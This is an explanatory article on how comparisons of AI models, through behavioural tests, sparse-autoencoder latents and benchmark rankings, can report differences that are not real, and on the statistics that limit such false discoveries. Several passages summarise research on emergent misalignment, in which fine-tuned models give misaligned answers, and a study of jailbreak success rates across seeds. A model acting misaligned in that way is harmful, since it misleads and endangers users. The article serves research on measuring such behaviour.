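# False discoveries when comparing two AI models

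## How a comparison of two models can report a difference that is not there

Model diffing means comparing two AI models to list how they differ. The pair may be two releases of a chatbot, a model before and after extra training, or two models that started from different data. The name comes from software, where programmers review a "diff", the list of lines that changed between two versions of a program. According to LessWrong, a discussion site that many AI safety researchers use, the phrase first appeared in a forum post on researcher Chris Olah's views. Anthropic's interpretability team then made it popular, suggesting that people might review a model's safety by studying what had changed since the last deployed version. Some researchers use the term only for the internal changes that come with fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Others apply it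 to behaviour too.

Unlike a software diff, a model diff is inexact. Language models pick their words partly at random. Training begins from random numbers and takes its examples in a random order. Several of the tools for reading a model's internals are small networks with random starting points. A single study may also check thousands of candidate differences. Any of these can produce a false discovery, meaning a reported difference that is absent or has a different cause from the one the researchers name. Such errors are hard to catch because, as *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) points out, ground truth is rarely available, so researchers usually have no correct list of differences to check the reported ones against.

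### Comparing behaviour and comparing internals

In a behavioural comparison, researchers give both models the same prompts and count how often some feature appears in the answers. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did this in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* while studying emergent misalignment, the tendency of a model that has learned bad behaviour in one narrow field to behave badly elsewhere. They fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct once on sound medical answers and once on subtly harmful ones. They then asked each version eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had another language model grade the replies. The version trained on harmful answers gave 55 misaligned replies out of 240 (22.92%), and the other version gave one (0.42%).

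An internal comparison compares the models' activations. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Everything the model computes about the text to predict the next word passes through these activations. Individual activations are often hard to interpret.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that researchers train to rewrite activations in a more readable form. It approximates a list of activations *h* as *Dz*, where *D* is a learned dictionary of directions and *z* is a list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero (notation from Barez, Wu and colleagues' 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Training balances closeness to the original activations against the number of nonzero coefficients.

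Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. Researchers guess what a latent stands for by reading the passages where its coefficient is highest, then give it a label such as "sarcasm" or "refusal". The SAE that Vetter and colleagues used for Llama has about 131,000 latents, 32 times the number of activations in the layer, and about 64 of them are active on a given token.

A probe is a classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict one property of the input from the model's activations, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative in tone. High accuracy means that the property can be recovered from the activations, but Barez and colleagues warn that the model may not use it.

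In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) applied one SAE to OpenAI's GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They ran both versions on 44 prompts and ranked 2.1 million latents by how much their average activation had risen. They then tested the top 1,000 by steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activations and seeing what the model writes. Ten latents controlled misalignment most strongly, including one they labelled a "toxic persona". The finding depends heavily on the steering step, because the ranking can include changes that are due to chance. If one comparison in twenty passes by chance, 2.1 million latents will produce about 105,000 spurious changes, and some of them will look large.

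### A difference and its cause

People can easily confuse the claim that two checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) differ with the claim that a change in data or training made them differ.

Suppose a researcher trains a model twice with the same recipe and data, changing only the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. The two models will have different weights and answer some prompts differently, and a comparison with enough prompts will detect this real difference. Now suppose the training data had also differed slightly, in a way that had no effect. The models would still differ because of the seed, but the researcher would probably attribute the difference to the data.

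*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in one setting. The researchers used models from 25 datasets, which they call data recipes, with three seeds each for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. They gave each of these models the same safety training under two further seeds, which produced 150 models of one billion parameters each. Then they collected 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreaks, which are prompts that wrap a harmful request in wording meant to get past the safety training.

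A study of pretraining data might compare one model from each of two recipes to find out which recipe yields models that refuse less. Among these models, such comparisons gave the opposite order to the six-model averages 23.4% of the time. Sampling noise can hardly explain these reversals, because each model's refusal rate comes from some 64,000 responses and sampling moves it by about 0.2 percentage points at most. The individual models really did differ, but one model estimates its recipe's average with a standard error of 3.44 points, and the recipes' averages have a spread of only 3.5 points. Using three base models per recipe reduces the standard error to 1.99 points.

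*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) made the same point earlier, using 25 copies of BERT, Google's early language model, trained with different seeds. It distinguishes an artifact, meaning a particular checkpoint, from the procedure that produced it, and it evaluates a procedure by averaging a score over seeds. If θ is that average under the ordinary procedure and θ′ is the average under a changed one, then the effect of the change is δ = θ′ − θ, and claiming that the change helped means claiming that δ is above zero. An estimate of δ has error from the pretraining seed, the fine-tuning seed and the choice of test questions, and a longer test reduces only the error from the questions. With one training run per procedure, a bigger benchmark therefore makes it more certain that the two checkpoints differ, but adds no evidence that the change in procedure caused the difference.

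Researchers can also attribute a pattern to the wrong cause if they leave out the starting model. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. They listed the 10,000 strongest links between latents in one layer and latents in a later layer that tend to be active together. After reinforcement learning, the links were heavily concentrated on a few latents. The base model showed the same concentration before any reinforcement learning, with the top 1% of its active latents in the later layer receiving 42.7% of the total weight. Researchers who studied only the later checkpoint could have attributed the concentration to reinforcement learning.

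### How many reported differences are false

A null hypothesis is a statement that there is nothing to find, which a statistical test may reject. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example that a single model, when asked to summarise a famous novel, writes more than 100 words at most 20% of the time. For two models, the null hypothesis might be that both write long summaries equally often.

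A null hypothesis that two models behave exactly the same is no use, because two checkpoints with different weights always differ numerically in their outputs. *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2020) describes the same problem in testing which parts of an input matter to a network. Any change to the input changes the output numerically, so the hypothesis of no effect is always false. A workable null must specify how large a difference has to be to count, or how much ordinary noise it has to exceed.

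The p-value of a test is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. Researchers commonly reject the null when the p-value is below 0.05. Rejecting a true null is a false positive. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference, and it depends on the size of the difference and the number of observations.

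None of these quantities gives the share of reported findings that are wrong. That share, for one particular set of reports, is the false discovery proportion:

FDP = (number of false reports) / (number of reports), counted as zero if there are no reports.

The false discovery rate (FDR) is its expected value, the average one would get over many repetitions of the whole study.

Take 1,000 candidate differences between two models, of which 50 are real. Let the power be 0.8 and the threshold 0.05. The tests pick up 0.8 × 50 = 40 of the real differences. They also flag 0.05 × 950 = 47.5 of the candidates where nothing differs. Of the 87 or so findings, about 54% are false, although every test had only a 5% chance of a false positive. In general, if π is the share of candidates that are real and α the threshold,

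FDR ≈ α(1 − π) / [α(1 − π) + power × π].

The FDR depends heavily on π, the fraction of candidate differences that are real, which nobody knows beforehand. *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* (Colquhoun, 2014) considers a case where 100 of 1,000 effects are real. With the same power and threshold, this gives 80 true reports and 45 false ones, an FDR of 36%. If half the candidates are real, the FDR falls to 6%. Low power raises it. Colquhoun notes that power near 0.5 is common in published studies. At that power, the example with 50 real differences would yield 25 true reports and the same 47 false ones, so about two thirds of the findings would be wrong.

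Real differences that pass a significance test also tend to look bigger than they are, because results that overestimate the difference by chance are more likely to pass. In Colquhoun's simulations, when the true difference was 1.0, the significant results showed an average difference of 1.14.

Colquhoun (2015), in *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra (2015)*, conceded that "false discovery rate" may have been the wrong name for what the earlier paper calculated, because statisticians mostly use the term for studies that run many tests at once, where standard corrections can limit the rate. The definition is the same in both settings, but a correction for many tests does not change the p-value of a single experiment, however unlikely the effect was to begin with.

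Madras and colleagues measured false discovery rates between 0.4 and 0.95 when language models searched for behaviour patterns without statistical control, so a rate above one half is not unusual.

### Null comparisons

The worked example assumed that the test lets through exactly 5% of the empty candidates. That assumption is often doubtful with language models. Researchers can check it with a null comparison, in which they run the whole method on two things that they know do not differ in the respect under test and count the differences it reports.

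*Measurement Under Selection* (2026) explains what a null comparison, one with no real differences, can measure. Every finding in such a comparison is false, so the false discovery proportion is one if there are any findings and zero if there are none. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of this proportion, so it equals the chance of getting at least one finding. This equality no longer holds once some of the differences are real, so a null comparison does not directly give the FDR of the comparison people care about.

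In a null comparison of 1,000 candidates, the test from the worked example would flag about 50. Comparing that number with the 87 findings from the real pair suggests that roughly half of those findings are noise. The researcher can make this estimate without knowing how many differences were real.

The false differences a null comparison can expose depend on how much of the process the researchers repeat. The table lists repetitions from weakest to strongest and ends with a different kind of control.

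| Comparison | What varies | Source of error it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights, sampled twice | The random draw of answers | Sampling noise, faults in the test, hardware effects |
| Same weights, measuring tool retrained | The seed of the SAE or probe | Instability of the tool |
| Same base model, new post-training seed | The order of training examples, sometimes the starting values of added weights | Luck in the later training |
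| Same data, new pretraining seed | The entire training run | Luck in the making of the model |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | The content of the fine-tuning | Side effects of fine-tuning as such |

Chang and colleagues sampled only 20 responses per prompt, so even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. To remove this sampling noise, they split each model's responses into two halves and correlated the halves to obtain a reliability ρ. They then divided the correlation between any two models *a* and *b* by √(ρₐρ_b).

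*Measured or Real?* (2026) describes a variant that needs no new answers. It keeps the real benchmark questions and, for each one, randomly reassigns the models' scores among the model names, so that no model can truly be better than another. Across four benchmarks, each shuffled 200 times, between 5.0% and 7.0% of shuffles contained at least one false difference. The target rate was 5%, and the gap is within the error of the simulation.

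Identical weights can also give different readings on different types of GPU. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt their lists of linked latents on the same type of GPU, the lists came out identical. On another type, the lists changed by about as much as they would with a new training seed. In an earlier version of the work, longer preference training seemed to move more and more runs outside the range of noise. That pattern turned out to be within the variation caused by hardware, so they withdrew that interpretation.

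In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same model and data, changing only the random seed. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents on the small model Pythia 160M and only 30% on the larger Llama 3 8B. Anyone who trained a separate SAE on each of two models and reported the unmatched latents as differences would therefore get a long list even if the models were identical. Applying one SAE to both models, as Wang and colleagues did, avoids this error. Crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained on both models at once, also avoid it but introduce other errors.

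Many groups can afford to repeat post-training on the same base model with a new seed, and doing so can considerably change how a result is read. Chen and colleagues measured the distance between two lists of links as the fraction of all their links that appear on only one list. Fine-tuning on examples moved Qwen3-1.7B by 0.057 to 0.061 from its base, while two fine-tuned copies that differed only in seed were 0.034 to 0.038 apart. The effect of fine-tuning is larger than the difference between seeds, but by much less than the distance from the base alone would suggest.

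A few reruns can support only weak statistical claims. If the base model were just another run of the same recipe, each of the *k* + 1 models would be equally likely to differ most from the rest. With *k* reruns, the p-value therefore cannot be shown to fall below 1/(*k* + 1), however wide the gap. For four reruns, that limit is 0.2.

Two models may still differ even when the measured difference between them is within the noise. After a small amount of reinforcement learning, a model had measurably improved at its task, but its links stayed within the range seen across reruns. Chen and colleagues call this a non-detection.

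Models built on the same base share any random variation from its pretraining, so repeating only the later training with new seeds cannot reveal that variation. In the jailbreak study, two models with the same base and different post-training seeds had per-prompt failure rates that correlated at 0.984 on average, after correction for sampling. The correlation fell to 0.811 when the pretraining seed changed but the data did not, and to 0.779 when the data recipe changed too. A researcher who compared two recipes prompt by prompt, with re-seeded safety training as the only null, would therefore have attributed to the data a difference that came mostly from the pretraining run.

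Fixing the seed does not help much either. Chang and colleagues pretrained one model twice more from its original seed, and small irregularities in GPU arithmetic made the runs diverge. The average correlation among the three versions was 0.844.

How much variation between training runs matters depends on what one measures. *PolyPythias* (2025), a collection with ten pretraining seeds at each of five model sizes, found language modelling largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. But overall scores can stay stable while the prompts a model fails on change from run to run. Checking for this is difficult because repeating a training run takes a lot of compute. Chang and colleagues cite a project whose seven-billion-parameter runs took about 15,000 GPU-hours each, and outsiders have only one run of each of the largest commercial models.

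**Fine-tuning a model on harmless data** provides a control for the changes that almost any fine-tuning brings, such as a new answer format or more medical vocabulary. It is not strictly a null comparison, because the two models have learned different things. Vetter and colleagues subtracted the average latent activations of the model trained on sound advice from those of the model trained on harmful advice, so that shifts common to both would cancel.

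Even after that subtraction, most of the 200 latents that had moved furthest in each direction had no apparent link to alignment and dealt with things like conversation structure or particular tokens. The team picked candidates by reading the latents' labels. To check this selection, they steered three of the models with 50 latents drawn at random from the same lists. The random latents induced misaligned answers at average rates of 0.06% to 0.20%, compared with 2.22% to 4.63% for the chosen ones.

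However, they used a single seed for all their fine-tuning, so some of the shifts in the lists may come from the particular training runs rather than the harmful advice. They reduced this risk somewhat by favouring latents that recurred across medical, legal and security training. Training several copies with different seeds on each side of the comparison would reduce it further. Wang and colleagues trained three such copies per advice dataset for their behavioural results.

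## Benchmark rankings and the number of comparisons behind them

A benchmark ranking sorts models by their scores on a shared set of questions, and readers usually take a higher place to mean a better model. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) tested how many places in one such ranking the data support. The scores come from Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models, which listed nine chatbots' results on MMLU, a 14,042-question multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The scores ranged from 69.4% for Llama 3 8B to 89.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

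Only the total scores were public, so Chandrahas built a list of right and wrong marks for each model to match its total. To compare two models, the software pools their marks and reassigns them at random many times. The p-value is the fraction of these reassignments in which the gap between the two scores is at least as large as the real one. Chandrahas tested all 36 pairs of the nine models and adjusted the p-values with Holm's procedure, one of three corrections explained below.

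| Higher model | Next model down | Gap (points) | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 0.8 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3 405B | 1.8 | 0.0036 |
| Llama 3 405B | GPT-4 (0125) | 2.2 | 0.0036 |
| GPT-4 (0125) | Llama 3 70B | 1.5 | 0.0036 |
| Llama 3 70B | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.0 | 0.065 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Mixtral 8x22B | 5.7 | 0.0036 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.2 | 0.0036 |
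| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 8B | 1.3 | 0.065 |

Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking, including the gap between the top two, are not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. How concerning this is depends on how precise the scores are and how the correction affected the results.

### The standard error of a score and of a difference

Most benchmark tables had no error bars when Miller (2024) set out the statistics for language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller treated the questions as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool. The standard error measures how much the score would typically vary from one draw to another. Miller recommended that researchers report the standard error, adjust it for related questions, reduce it by sampling several answers per question, compare models question by question, and calculate beforehand whether a test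 is large enough.

Suppose a model answers a fraction *p* of the questions correctly. Each mark is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* independent marks divides the variance by *n*, which gives

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

GPT-4o's score of 89.1% on 14,042 questions has a standard error of 0.26 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or about half a point. If two models answer separate sets of questions, the variance of the gap between their scores is the sum of the scores' variances. The gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o then has a standard error of 0.37 points, so the observed gap of 0.8 points is 2.2 standard errors.

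Two models that answer the same questions allow a paired comparison. The researcher subtracts one mark from the other on each question and works with the differences, whose variance is

Var(*a* − *b*) = Var(*a*) + Var(*b*) − 2 Cov(*a*, *b*).

The covariance is positive when the models tend to miss the same questions. Suppose model A gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and model B gets 770. If they answered separate question sets, the 3-point gap would have a standard error of 1.84 points and a p-value of about 0.10. If they answered the same questions and both missed 130 of them, A alone would be right on 100 questions, B alone would be right on 70, and their scores would match on the other 830. The variance of the per-question difference would be 170/1,000 − 0.03² = 0.169, which gives a standard error of 1.30 points and a p-value of about 0.02. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would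 share only about 46 misses, and using the same questions would not reduce the standard error.

Real models overlap about as much as the two in this example. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb for many benchmarks, the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. Pairing therefore removes roughly half the variance of the difference.

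### Questions that come in groups

These formulas assume that the questions are independent. But reading tests often have several questions about one passage, and the multilingual maths test MGSM repeats each problem in many languages. A model that misreads the passage or cannot solve the problem may get every question in that group, or cluster, wrong, so the test provides less information than the same number of independent questions would.

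Miller's correction adds the products of the deviations within each cluster:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*),

where *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the scores on two different questions from the same cluster, *s̄* is the average score, and the sum runs over all such ordered pairs. If every cluster has *m* questions whose scores correlate at *r*, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. On Anthropic's models, Miller found clustered standard errors 1.88 times the ordinary ones on MGSM and 3.05 times on the reading test DROP. With ten versions of each problem, a correlation of about 0.28 is enough to produce the MGSM figure. The same correction applies to a paired comparison, with the differences in place of the scores.

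*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that clustered standard errors are too small when there are few clusters, and that evaluations often draw their problems from only two to ten sources.

### Thirty-six tests at once

Comparing every pair among nine models takes 36 tests. If the models were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 0.05 threshold would be 1 − 0.95³⁶, or about 84%. The tests are not independent, because each model takes part in eight of them. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models, which make six pairs, and found at least one significant difference in 19.2% of runs. With independent tests, the rate would be 26.5%. Overlap between the tests lowers the rate somewhat but leaves it far above 5%.

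Three standard corrections deal with this, and they can disagree. Suppose six comparisons give the p-values below. Without a correction, five of them pass.

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 0.027 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 0.030 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
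| 0.400 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

**Bonferroni** divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With six tests, the threshold becomes 0.05/6, and only the smallest p-value passes. If there is no real difference in any of the six comparisons, the chance that at least one p-value falls below this threshold is at most 6 × 0.05/6, or 5%, regardless of how the tests depend on one another.

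**Holm's method** gives the same guarantee with less loss of power. The researcher compares the p-values, from smallest to largest, with 0.05/6, then 0.05/5, then 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first failure. Two comparisons pass here, because the third p-value, 0.027, exceeds its limit of 0.0125. The guarantee holds even though the limit rises at each step. If *k* of the comparisons involve no real difference, at least *k* p-values remain when the researcher reaches the first of these, so its limit is at most 0.05/*k*. The chance that any of the *k* p-values falls below 0.05/*k* is at most 5%.

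**Benjamini–Hochberg** controls the false discovery rate instead, so it tolerates some false reports. The researcher finds the largest p-value that is no greater than its rank times 0.05/6, then reports that result and every one with a smaller p-value. The fourth-smallest p-value, 0.030, is below its limit of 0.0333, so four results pass, including the one at 0.027, which is above its own limit. A cutoff *t* lets through at most about 6*t* comparisons with no real difference, so among *i* reports the false share is about 6*t*/*i*, which the rule keeps at or below 5%. The proof covers independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence. Comparisons among the same few models do not always meet those conditions, but methods based on e-values, another measure of evidence, can work without them.

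### What the correction did to the MMLU ranking

By a normal approximation from the published scores, the three doubtful MMLU gaps have uncorrected p-values of about 0.017, 0.025 and 0.029. Each would be significant at the 0.05 level if tested alone. All three would also remain significant under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, because all 36 p-values are below 0.05.

The three differences fail under Holm's procedure, but the total of 36 comparisons has little effect on that result. The other 33 differences are clear and pass first, which leaves these three with limits of 0.05/3, 0.05/2 and 0.05. The limits would be the same if Chandrahas had tested only the eight neighbouring pairs. The three have identical adjusted p-values because the procedure never lets an adjusted p-value be smaller than the one before it in the order. The repeated 0.0036 is 36 × 0.0001, where 0.0001 is presumably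 the smallest p-value that some 10,000 reshuffles could give.

The lack of pairing matters more. Chandrahas had no per-question marks and had to treat the models as if they had taken separate tests, so the paper calls three an upper bound on the number of non-significant gaps. By Wang's rule of thumb, a paired test would put the three gaps at 3.1 to 3.4 standard errors, with p-values below 0.002, and all three would be significant under Holm's procedure. The gaps are therefore probably larger than the noise from the choice of questions, but the published totals alone are not enough to confirm this.

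Mandujano Reyes compared six small open models with similar scores, using 1,497 questions in 14 subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The scores were 29.1% for Mistral-7B-v0.1, 27.8% for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, 27.1% for Yi-6B-Chat, 25.5% for Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, 25.3% for Yi-6B and 23.8% for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1. Mandujano Reyes had the per-question answers, so the models' results could be paired by question, which reduced the standard error of the difference between two scores from about 1.6 points to 1.3.

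Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly before correction, and three still did after either a Bonferroni or a Holm correction. In those three, the top two models each beat the last one, and Mistral-7B-v0.1 beat Yi-6B. Models next to each other in the ranking differed by at most 1.6 points, which was too little to be significant even without a correction.

The third result is fragile. Mandujano Reyes also fitted a mixed-effects model, which estimates the models' scores together with the difficulty of each subject and question. There, the comparison of Mistral-7B-v0.1 with Yi-6B had a p-value of 0.0034, just over the Bonferroni limit of 0.0033, so only two pairs remained significant. The mixed-effects model assumes that a hard subject is equally hard for all six models. If one of them were especially good at law, for example, the reported errors would be too small for a claim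 about subjects outside the test.

### Noise from questions, answers and judges

So far, the noise has come mainly from the choice of questions. Language models also give different answers to the same question, and Wang splits the total variance accordingly:

total variance = variance between questions of the model's average score + average variance of its answers to one question.

Running a benchmark again on the same questions measures only the answer noise. Suppose two models score 50 and 52 out of 100 on a true-or-false test, and each gives the same answer every time it sees a question. Every rerun would repeat the two-point gap, but another 100 questions could easily reverse it.

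Wang found that in paired comparisons, most of the noise usually comes from randomness in the models' answers, which researchers can reduce by sampling more answers per question. On the coding test HumanEval, which has 164 problems, two models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test with one answer per problem. Either pairing or averaging over several answers lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

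The balance between answer noise and question noise depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. On another coding test, answer noise was larger than question noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total hardly changed. Lowering the temperature is therefore no substitute for averaging, and Miller had already advised against lowering it. Wang's data cover only tests with right and wrong answers and are not adjusted for clusters.

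Many benchmarks use a language model as the judge, which adds further error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured how much results change with the judge, the wording of the prompt and other settings. In tests of safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than standard errors that accounted for these choices.

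The safety test used three judges and 141 responses from four chatbots. Terms involving the judge made up 73% of the variance, and adding questions does not remove this error. Messing also had three language models judge matches from the ranking site Chatbot Arena under five prompt wordings. Each match is a pair of chatbot answers to the same request. In a simulation that drew on these judgements, nominal 95% intervals built from one judge and one wording had reasonable coverage with 100 matches. With 2,000 matches, they contained the average over all the judges and wordings only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result for that one judge and wording.

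In Messing's analysis of MMLU, which needs no judge, prompt wording accounted for under 3% of the variance of the average score on 200 questions. Accuracy still ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. That 1.4-point range is wider than any of the three doubtful gaps in the Llama 3 table. Much of the shift would cancel out if all the models had the same prompt, but Chandrahas notes that readers cannot tell from the table whether Meta ran every model itself or copied some scores from other companies' reports.

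Messing also reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The published intervals reflect only reruns of the same tasks, and they separate 4 of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models. Messing's intervals also cover the choice of tasks and of harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs its steps, and they separate none of the pairs. These intervals are meant to hold for new harnesses, so someone who will use only one harness can accept narrower ones. Neither set of intervals includes variation between training runs.

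### A current ranking

Arena (2026), the successor to Chatbot Arena, asks people to vote for the better of two chatbot answers. On 22 November 2026 it ranked 427 models from 9.2 million votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 1,527 points, 7 more than the next model. An undated table from Arena gives an interval for each score and the range of places each model could plausibly hold. The top two models in that table have 1,526 ± 10 and 1,522 ± 5 points, and either could be anywhere from first to third. The model listed ninth could be anywhere from fourth to twentieth. These ranges do not support treating the listed places as an exact order.

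Some of the newest tests are very small. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm's index of model ability combines nine tests, including one with 66 tasks and one with 40. The firm runs the first three times and the second five times, which reduces the noise from variation in a model's answers but not the noise from the choice of questions. If a model solves half of the 66 tasks in a single run, its score has a standard error of 6.2 percentage points. Even that may understate the uncertainty, because the usual confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many observations follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, a 2025 position paper, found that such intervals are usually far too narrow on small benchmarks and advises against using them with fewer than a few hundred questions.

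### How many questions a one-point gap needs

Correction has a cost, and some researchers may object that it hides real differences. Miller's sample-size formula shows how large the cost is. To detect a true gap δ with 80% power, a researcher needs

*n* = (*z* + 0.84)² × *V* / δ²

independent questions, where *V* is the variance of the difference on one question and *z* is the number of standard errors the test requires. A single test at 0.05 requires 1.96. A Bonferroni correction for 36 tests raises this to 3.20. In Miller's own example, with *V* = 1/9, a 3-point gap takes 969 questions. A one-point gap takes nine times as many. The table applies the formula to a one-point gap with one answer per question, taking *V* for the paired rows from Wang's rule of thumb.

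| Comparison | *V* | Questions for one test | Questions with Bonferroni for 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired, both models near 90% | 0.09 | 7,100 | 14,700 |
| Paired, both models near 50% | 0.25 | 19,600 | 40,800 |
| Unpaired, both models near 50% | 0.50 | 39,200 | 81,600 |

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real differences between models harder to detect. A test with 7,100 questions has an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gap between two models that score near 90%, but the Bonferroni correction cuts that chance to about 35%. A non-significant gap in a corrected ranking is therefore weak evidence that two models are equal.

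Using Bonferroni to correct for all 36 pairs only about doubles the number of questions needed, and so does using unpaired instead of paired tests. A researcher who switches from uncorrected unpaired tests to Bonferroni-corrected paired tests therefore needs almost the same number of questions as before. Holm's procedure needs fewer questions than Bonferroni when many of the differences are clear, and averaging several answers per question lowers *V* further. With a few hundred questions and one answer to each, a one-point gap can't be detected reliably, with or without a correction.

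## Fine-tuning the same recipe with different seeds

The error bars in a benchmark ranking describe finished models, but researchers who develop training methods usually want to know whether one recipe (a choice of data and training settings) produces better models than another. They often train one model per recipe and compare the scores. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, describe several weeks of such comparisons, most of which they later had to discard.

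Researchers were fine-tuning open models to reason in Greek. When scores on their Greek benchmark failed to rise, they suspected the training data and built five more datasets, none of which helped. They then retrained one configuration, changing only the seed, and its score moved by 7.7 points, more than any difference between recipes that they had been interpreting.

### Three runs of one recipe

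Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with LoRA, which keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. The seed set the random starting values of some of these matrices and the order of the training examples. The data, settings, number of steps and benchmark stayed the same across runs. At test time the model always output its most likely next token, so sampling added no noise.

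| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The standard deviation of the three averages is 4.4 points. Each average combines mathematics, commonsense and logic scores, and the fall in logic accounts for about 6.9 of the 7.5 points between seeds 42 and 43. Logic scores were unstable because models could drift towards a default answer. In one case, changing only the seed cut the share of true statements that a model labelled as true from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model answered "unknown" more often.

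Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that roughly one run in three collapses like this. Three runs are too few to establish that rate, since one failure in three is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 91%.

They estimate the error from the choice of 1,000 questions as ±3.4 points and the variation from training as roughly twice that. If ±3.4 is a 95% margin, as such figures usually are, the standard error is about 1.7 points, and the standard deviation between seeds is about 2.5 times the standard error.

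They then required an effect to exceed the 7.7-point range, which is too lenient a threshold for comparing single runs. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4.4, two runs of the same recipe will differ by more than 7.7 points about 22% of the time. A gap between two single runs would have to exceed about 12 points to be significant at the 0.05 level.

### Which claims survived

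The new runs invalidated five conclusions that Kirouane and Petrocheilos had already written. The differences they had been explaining came from better data selection, better datasets and a changed training schedule. They also stopped naming a best model for each subject, because a rerun would probably have picked a different one.

They also tested data selection by keeping the 15,607 training examples whose reasoning showed the most backtracking and checking. They predicted that this subset would beat a random one of the same size by more than 2 points, but it scored 69.5 and the random one scored 69.0. They conclude that selection does nothing, but each score comes from a single run, so the experiment could easily have missed a benefit of several points.

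One claim about accuracy partly held up. About half of the training data included written-out reasoning, and models trained only on that half seemed to do better than models that also had a second phase of training on all the data. A single comparison showed a gap of 6.3 points, which is within the noise. But by then the project had produced 15 separately trained models of these two kinds, and the six reasoning-only models averaged 73.6, compared with 66.7 for the other nine. Of the 5,005 ways to pick six models out of 15, only about four give a gap at least this large in either direction (p = 0.0008).

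That calculation assumes the 15 models are otherwise interchangeable, but they also differed in dataset version. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos compared only models with the same version, 16 rearrangements remained and the observed one ranked second, for a p-value of 0.125. The effect is plausible, but confirming it would take a new experiment with the dataset versions balanced.

The claims about the language and length of the reasoning held up much better. The original model never reasoned in Greek in 1,000 attempts, while the fine-tuned models did so about 98% of the time. All three seeds gave Greek reasoning, with typical lengths of 132, 148 and 152 words, compared with about 1,010 for the original model. Other measures of behaviour can vary more between seeds. The share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41% across the same three runs.

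Fine-tuning with new seeds also cannot reveal a measurement error that affects every run. All twelve fine-tuned models scored lower than the original on commonsense questions, by 3.0 points, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos took this for forgetting. When they asked the same questions again but requested only a letter as the answer, the fine-tuned models scored 1.7 points higher than the original.

### Why an error bar over questions misses this variation

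An error bar over questions is calculated from the spread of one model's scores, so it doesn't measure how much the results would change with another seed. If a seed produces a model that is 5 points worse overall, the model's average is lower, but the spread of scores around that average is about the same.

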